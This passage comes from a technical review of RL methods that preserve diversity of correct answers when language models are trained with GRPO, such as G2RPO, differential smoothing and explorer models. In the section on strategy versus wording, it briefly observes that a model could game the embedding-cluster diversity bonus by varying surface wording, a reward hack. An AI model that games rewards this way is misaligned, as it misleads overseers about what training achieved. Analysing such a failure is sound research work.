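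Under GRPO, the softmax-gradient flow raises the logit of correct mode $j$ at the rate $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,y_j$. To get the effect of the bonus, we multiply it by the mode's probability, $(1-p)\,y_j$, and by the step size:

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,y_j\,B_j = \eta\,\lambda\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{K} - y_j\right)$$

The factor $y_j$ cancels the $1/y_j$ in the bonus. What remains is a constant, which is the same for all correct modes, minus a term proportional to the mode's share. The ratio of two correct modes therefore follows

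$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{y_i}{y_j} = \eta\,(1-p)\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} - \lambda\right)(y_i - y_j)$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, the larger mode's share shrinks and the shares even out. That threshold is 3 when 90% of answers are wrong and 1 when half are. To keep the effect steady as the model improves, Rad and colleagues set $\lambda = \lambda_0\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The competition then runs at $1-\lambda_0$ times its normal speed, so it stops at $\lambda_0 = 1$. The main experiments use $\lambda_0 = 1.5$, which makes it run in reverse at half its normal speed.

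Suppose a group of 16 has eight correct answers, six by algebra and two by geometry. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1, so algebra receives a total push of 6 and geometry 2. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the bonus is −0.5 for each algebra answer and +1.5 for each geometry answer. The totals become 3 for algebra and 5 for geometry, so the less common method now gets the larger push.

This is negative frequency-dependent selection, but only among modes that the group contains. In the formula, even the rarest mode gets a steady push, but the algorithm can reward only the answers it samples. A mode with 0.1% of the correct answers appears in fewer than 1% of groups with eight correct rollouts, and when all the correct answers in a group use one method, the bonus is zero. A method that has nearly vanished therefore gets little help unless training also replays stored examples of it. The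 published code also switches the bonus off in groups without errors, although the text recommends keeping it on.

### A side effect that tests the theory

Under the softmax-gradient flow, the bonus also slows learning. The common correct modes receive a negative bonus, and the flow gives extra weight to common modes, so the net effect is to lower the total probability of correct answers. Rad and colleagues compensate by adding the same negative amount to the advantage of every wrong answer:

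$$B_{\text{wrong}} = \lambda\,\frac{1/K - S_{\text{right}}}{p\,(S_{\text{right}} + S_{\text{wrong}})}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are the concentrations of the correct and wrong modes. This correction partly revives the competition among correct modes, so they also increase $\lambda$ to make up for it.

The replicator equation predicts instead that a bonus averaging to zero over the correct answers has no effect on the wrong-answer mass, and that the correction for wrong answers makes training faster than ordinary GRPO. In the experiments, the uncorrected bonus slowed the fall in errors during the middle of the run, and a stronger bonus slowed it more. With the correction, the error curve stayed close to GRPO's. Both results favour the softmax-gradient flow, but they are not conclusive, because the uncorrected bonus might also slow learning by promoting less reliable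 methods.

The increase in diversity is weaker evidence, since both theories predict it. Under the replicator equation, any positive bonus for rare correct modes evens out their shares. Under the softmax-gradient flow, a bonus with $\lambda_0$ below 1 only slows the leading mode's takeover. The published runs used $\lambda_0$ values of 0, 1.5 and 3. A run with $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ would distinguish the theories if a reliable measure could track the leading method.

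### The experiment with G2RPO

Rad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers had already trained to reason at length, and a 14-billion-parameter base model. They trained both for eight passes over about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. To identify modes, they used a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then grouped answers whose numbers were close. The table shows the average number of correct clusters per group, their concentration, and accuracy on two competition exams of 30 problems each.

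| | Correct clusters | Concentration | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 2.35 | 0.80 | 52.1% | 38.7% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.97 | 0.84 | 60.4% | 46.7% |
| 7B, G2RPO | 6.40 | 0.46 | 61.8% | 48.9% |
| 14B, before training | 3.36 | 0.47 | 13.8% | 9.2% |
| 14B, GRPO | 1.45 | 0.81 | 45.9% | 37.5% |
| 14B, G2RPO | 10.25 | 0.15 | 53.8% | 40.3% |

Training with GRPO cut the number of clusters by 16% in the smaller model and 57% in the larger one. Training with G2RPO raised it by 172% and 205%, leaving 3.2 and 7.1 times as many clusters as GRPO. Accuracy was 1.4 to 7.9 points higher with G2RPO than with GRPO, but three of the four differences amount to less than one exam problem, and the largest to between two and three.

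The theory does not explain the higher accuracy. Even with the correction for wrong answers, errors disappear at a rate proportional to $S_{\text{right}} + S_{\text{wrong}}$, so a more varied set of correct answers should slow learning. If the gain is real, it probably comes from something left out of a model that treats prompts in isolation, such as methods that carry over between problems.

### Strategy or wording?

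The clusters probably do not correspond to methods. The larger model had 10.25 correct clusters in groups of 16, or at most about 1.6 correct answers per cluster. Few competition problems have ten different solutions that one model would find in 16 attempts. The larger model's next-token entropy also rose from 0.87 to 1.90 nats, which suggests its wording became much more varied.

The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is also a problem because by default it reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text, and the answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Unless Rad and colleagues changed that setting, the clusters reflect how an answer begins. They may still be useful, because Zhou and Li found that training suppressed the openings of solutions much more than the later steps. But openings can also differ in tone when the method is the same.

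The training reward depended on these clusters, so a model could earn the bonus by varying whatever the embedding model detects. This would be a reward hack, but it would look like a success when measured by cluster count.

Rad and colleagues also examined one geometry problem more closely. They used embeddings to cluster 32 answers from each version of the 7-billion-parameter model, then read representative answers to identify each cluster's proof strategy. Before training, 27 answers were in the largest cluster and the other five were spread across three more. After GRPO, there were two clusters, with 30 and 2 answers. After G2RPO, there were five, with 19, 6, 4, 2 and 1 answers, and the smaller clusters included proofs by coordinate geometry and by a formula for the area of a cyclic quadrilateral. The G2RPO answers were about as diverse as 2.4 equally common clusters, compared with 1.4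 before training and 1.1 after GRPO. Because the representative answers use different strategies, this is better evidence that the bonus can preserve real alternatives, but it covers only one problem and the counts depend on the embeddings.

A stronger test would use tasks like those in ModeBench, where a program identifies the method. An experimenter could train with the embedding-based bonus and check whether the number of methods rises along with the number of clusters.

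### Rewarding improbable correct answers

Differential smoothing, the method of Gai and colleagues, needs no clusters, because it uses the probability of the answer itself. The advantage becomes

$$A_i - \gamma_p\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\ \text{ if correct}, \qquad A_i + \gamma_n\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\ \text{ if wrong}$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so an improbable correct answer receives a large bonus and an improbable wrong answer receives a large penalty. The penalty concentrates the wrong answers on a few common mistakes, which should speed up the removal of wrong answers under the softmax-gradient flow.

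Combined with a KL penalty, the method can widen the mixture of correct answers, unlike the penalty alone. If the bonus uses probabilities under the reference model, each correct answer ends up with a probability proportional to

$$(\pi_i^{\text{ref}})^{\,1-\gamma_p/\beta}$$

With $\gamma_p$ at half of $\beta$, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. With $\gamma_p = \beta$, all correct answers become equally likely.

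Gai and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to two biases. First, a correct answer can gain probability only if it is sampled, which favors common answers. Second, its gain is proportional to its original probability. But proportional gains leave the ratio between two correct answers unchanged, as in the KL equilibrium, so only the first bias reduces variety among correct answers. Gai and colleagues also state a theorem that differential smoothing is at least as accurate and as diverse as an entropy bonus, but the printed inequality for diversity is reversed under their own definition.

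In experiments on mathematics benchmarks with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over GRPO. A separate comparison with the base model used up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The figures are changes from the base model in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
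| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| Differential smoothing | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

Differential smoothing did slightly worse than GRPO at 64 attempts but avoided the drop in performance at very large numbers of attempts. This shows that the method helps the model retain rare successes. Whether selection or drift had been removing them remains unclear, because a bonus for rare correct answers would counteract both.

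The runs also suggest that restricting the bonus to correct answers matters because, when a problem has few correct solutions, most of the extra variety from an ordinary entropy bonus consists of mistakes. The ordinary bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, where problems had 15.7 correct solutions on average, but lowered it by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had 1.5 on average.

The method's weakness is that an answer's probability is a poor guide to how common its strategy is. Rad and colleagues illustrate this with random sequences of 80 tokens from a vocabulary of five. The sequences follow no strategy, yet the most probable sequence in a group of ten was on average about $10^{12.7}$ times as likely as the least probable, a difference of 29 nats. With $\gamma_p = 0.03$, the value Gai and colleagues used for Countdown, this difference would change the advantage by almost 0.9, about as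 much as the difference between a right answer and an average one. The bonus also favours longer correct answers, since each extra token lowers the answer's probability.

### Penalizing similarity

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose an objective that takes content into account. It adds two terms to the expected reward:

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i + a\,H - b\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}\,\pi_i\pi_j$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over whole answers, and $k_{ij}$ measures the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$. The last sum is the average similarity between two randomly drawn answers. If $k_{ij}$ is 1 for answers that use the same method and 0 otherwise, the sum equals the concentration of methods. The entropy term acts like mutation. The similarity term resembles competition between species that need the same food, because an answer loses fitness when similar answers are common.

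Suppose a problem has three correct answers, of which two are the same algebra proof in different words and one uses geometry. The entropy term alone would make all three equally likely, giving algebra two thirds of the total probability. Adding a similarity term with $b = 5a$ changes the split to about 53% algebra and 47% geometry.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that when the objective includes some entropy and a suitable measure of similarity, it has a single maximum, where every answer has some probability, and the replicator flow leads there. This guarantees stability but not accuracy. With an entropy weight of 0.1 and no similarity term, each wrong answer is $e^{-10}$ times as likely as a correct one. About 66,000 wrong answers would together be as likely as three correct ones, and far more wrong answers than that are possible. The entropy weight must therefore be very small,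 or a KL penalty must keep nonsense improbable.

The similarity penalty applies only to correct answers, so that it does not reward varied mistakes. It must also stay smaller than the reward for being correct, or wrong answers gain the advantage. Comparing the 120 pairs in a group of 16 takes little compute, but the result depends on a good measure of similarity. If the measure reflects wording, the objective will preserve differences in wording. The mathematics shows that such a balance can exist, but the simulation with twelve answers cannot show what drawbacks it would have in a language model.

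### Rewarding a varied set

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*, reward models that design molecules and proteins for the diversity of a whole set of answers. If all members of a single group received the same diversity reward, subtracting the group mean would cancel it, so the method samples several groups for the same task and compares each group's diversity with that of the others. It gives more of the credit to members whose removal would make their group less diverse.

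This looks like group selection in biology, in which whole groups succeed or fail together. But the groups are random samples from one policy, and they last for only one training step. If diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs, we can calculate how one member changes it. In a group of size $n$, a member of type $i$ lowers the expected diversity by

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_j k_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

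apart from a constant. On average, then, a plain group reward has the same effect as a similarity penalty with $b$ proportional to $1/n$. In a group of 64, one member's influence is small compared with the random variation among the other 63. This explains why dividing the credit by individual contribution helped in the experiments.

Ye and colleagues generated candidates with settings ranging from cautious to highly random, and measured the area under the curve formed by the best combinations of quality and diversity. For molecules designed to fit a given protein, the area was 0.063 with the group reward and 0.010 with GRPO. For new proteins, the areas were 0.369 and 0.214. For general small molecules, the group reward scored about the same as a method that selects diverse batches for training (0.076 and 0.077). The group reward used as many samples as GRPO but needed extra computation for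 the comparisons.

These results show that the method works where chemists and biologists have direct measures of similarity. They do not test the theory of competition among equally correct answers, because quality in these tasks is a continuous score. In mathematics, the reward would also have to exclude wrong answers, because they can easily be diverse.

Novelty is a poor substitute for diversity. In one comparison on protein sequences, a version of GRPO that penalized similarity to past samples moved into a distant, narrow region of sequences, while the group reward spread the samples over several clusters and kept them there.

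### Smaller models as explorers

The method of Xu and colleagues resembles immigration more closely, because some of the training answers come from another model. At first, a smaller model from the same family, with fixed weights, writes most or all of the rollouts. The larger model's share gradually increases until training becomes ordinary GRPO. When the smaller model had 1.7 billion parameters and the larger had 8 billion, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 8.8% higher than with standard GRPO. Sampling also took less computation, since the smaller model needs less per answer.

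Xu and colleagues argue that a small model is a better source of variety than a higher sampling temperature. Temperature adds independent randomness at each token, which can disrupt a long chain of reasoning. If every token has at least a 1% chance of departing from a given solution, the chance of following that solution for 500 tokens is less than 1%. A different model makes consistent choices, so its answers can follow a coherent alternative.

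Whether these immigrants change the competition between methods depends on how the algorithm weights them. If the update treats them like the learner's own rollouts, the logit of mode $i$ changes at the rate $\eta q_i(A_i - \bar A_q)$, where $q_i$ is the mode's probability under the explorer and $\bar A_q$ is the average advantage of the explorer's answers. A method that is rare in the learner but common in the explorer would then grow quickly. This would break the loop in which a common method reinforces itself, but it would also move the learner towards the method the explorer uses most.

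When rollouts come from another policy, the explorer, the standard correction multiplies each update by the answer's probability under the learner divided by its probability under the explorer. The full correction restores the average update of ordinary GRPO, so immigration (adding the explorer's answers) would change only the noise. Clipped or partial corrections have an effect between those of full correction and no correction.

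The gain in accuracy does not show that the larger model kept more methods. The argument that small models are more varied also relies on pass@k, which does not count methods. Once the larger model generates its own samples again, methods compete as before. A direct test would count correct methods before and after this switch.

### Averaging weights with an earlier checkpoint

Dang and colleagues average a model's current weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, usually in equal parts. They first fine-tuned models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters to imitate worked solutions in mathematics. During this training, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger $k$ peaked early and then fell. Averaging the weights recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1.

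To explain the recovery, they look at how success rates vary between problems. For two attempts, the relation is exact:

$$\text{pass@2} = 1 - \big(m^2 + v\big)$$

where $m$ is the average error rate and $v$ its variance across problems. If a model fails 40% of the time on every problem, pass@2 is 84%. If it always fails on 40% of the problems and never on the rest, pass@2 is only 60%. Longer fine-tuning lowered the average error but pushed success rates towards 0 and 1. Averaging the weights reduced both the error and the variance, whereas a higher sampling temperature reduced the variance at the cost of more errors.

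Averaging also helped when Dang and colleagues continued training with GRPO. The averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. A varied starting point should help because a KL penalty can preserve the initial proportions but not improve them. Averaging needs no extra training, only a stored checkpoint and a choice of how heavily to weight it.

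The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than either checkpoint. If it had simply drawn half its answers from each, its score would lie between theirs, so it must produce answers differently from both. Averaging checkpoints is therefore unlike bringing back individuals from an ancestral population, for example by germinating old seeds. The main experiments averaged checkpoints from imitation training, before any reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether averaging would restore methods that GRPO itself has suppressed.
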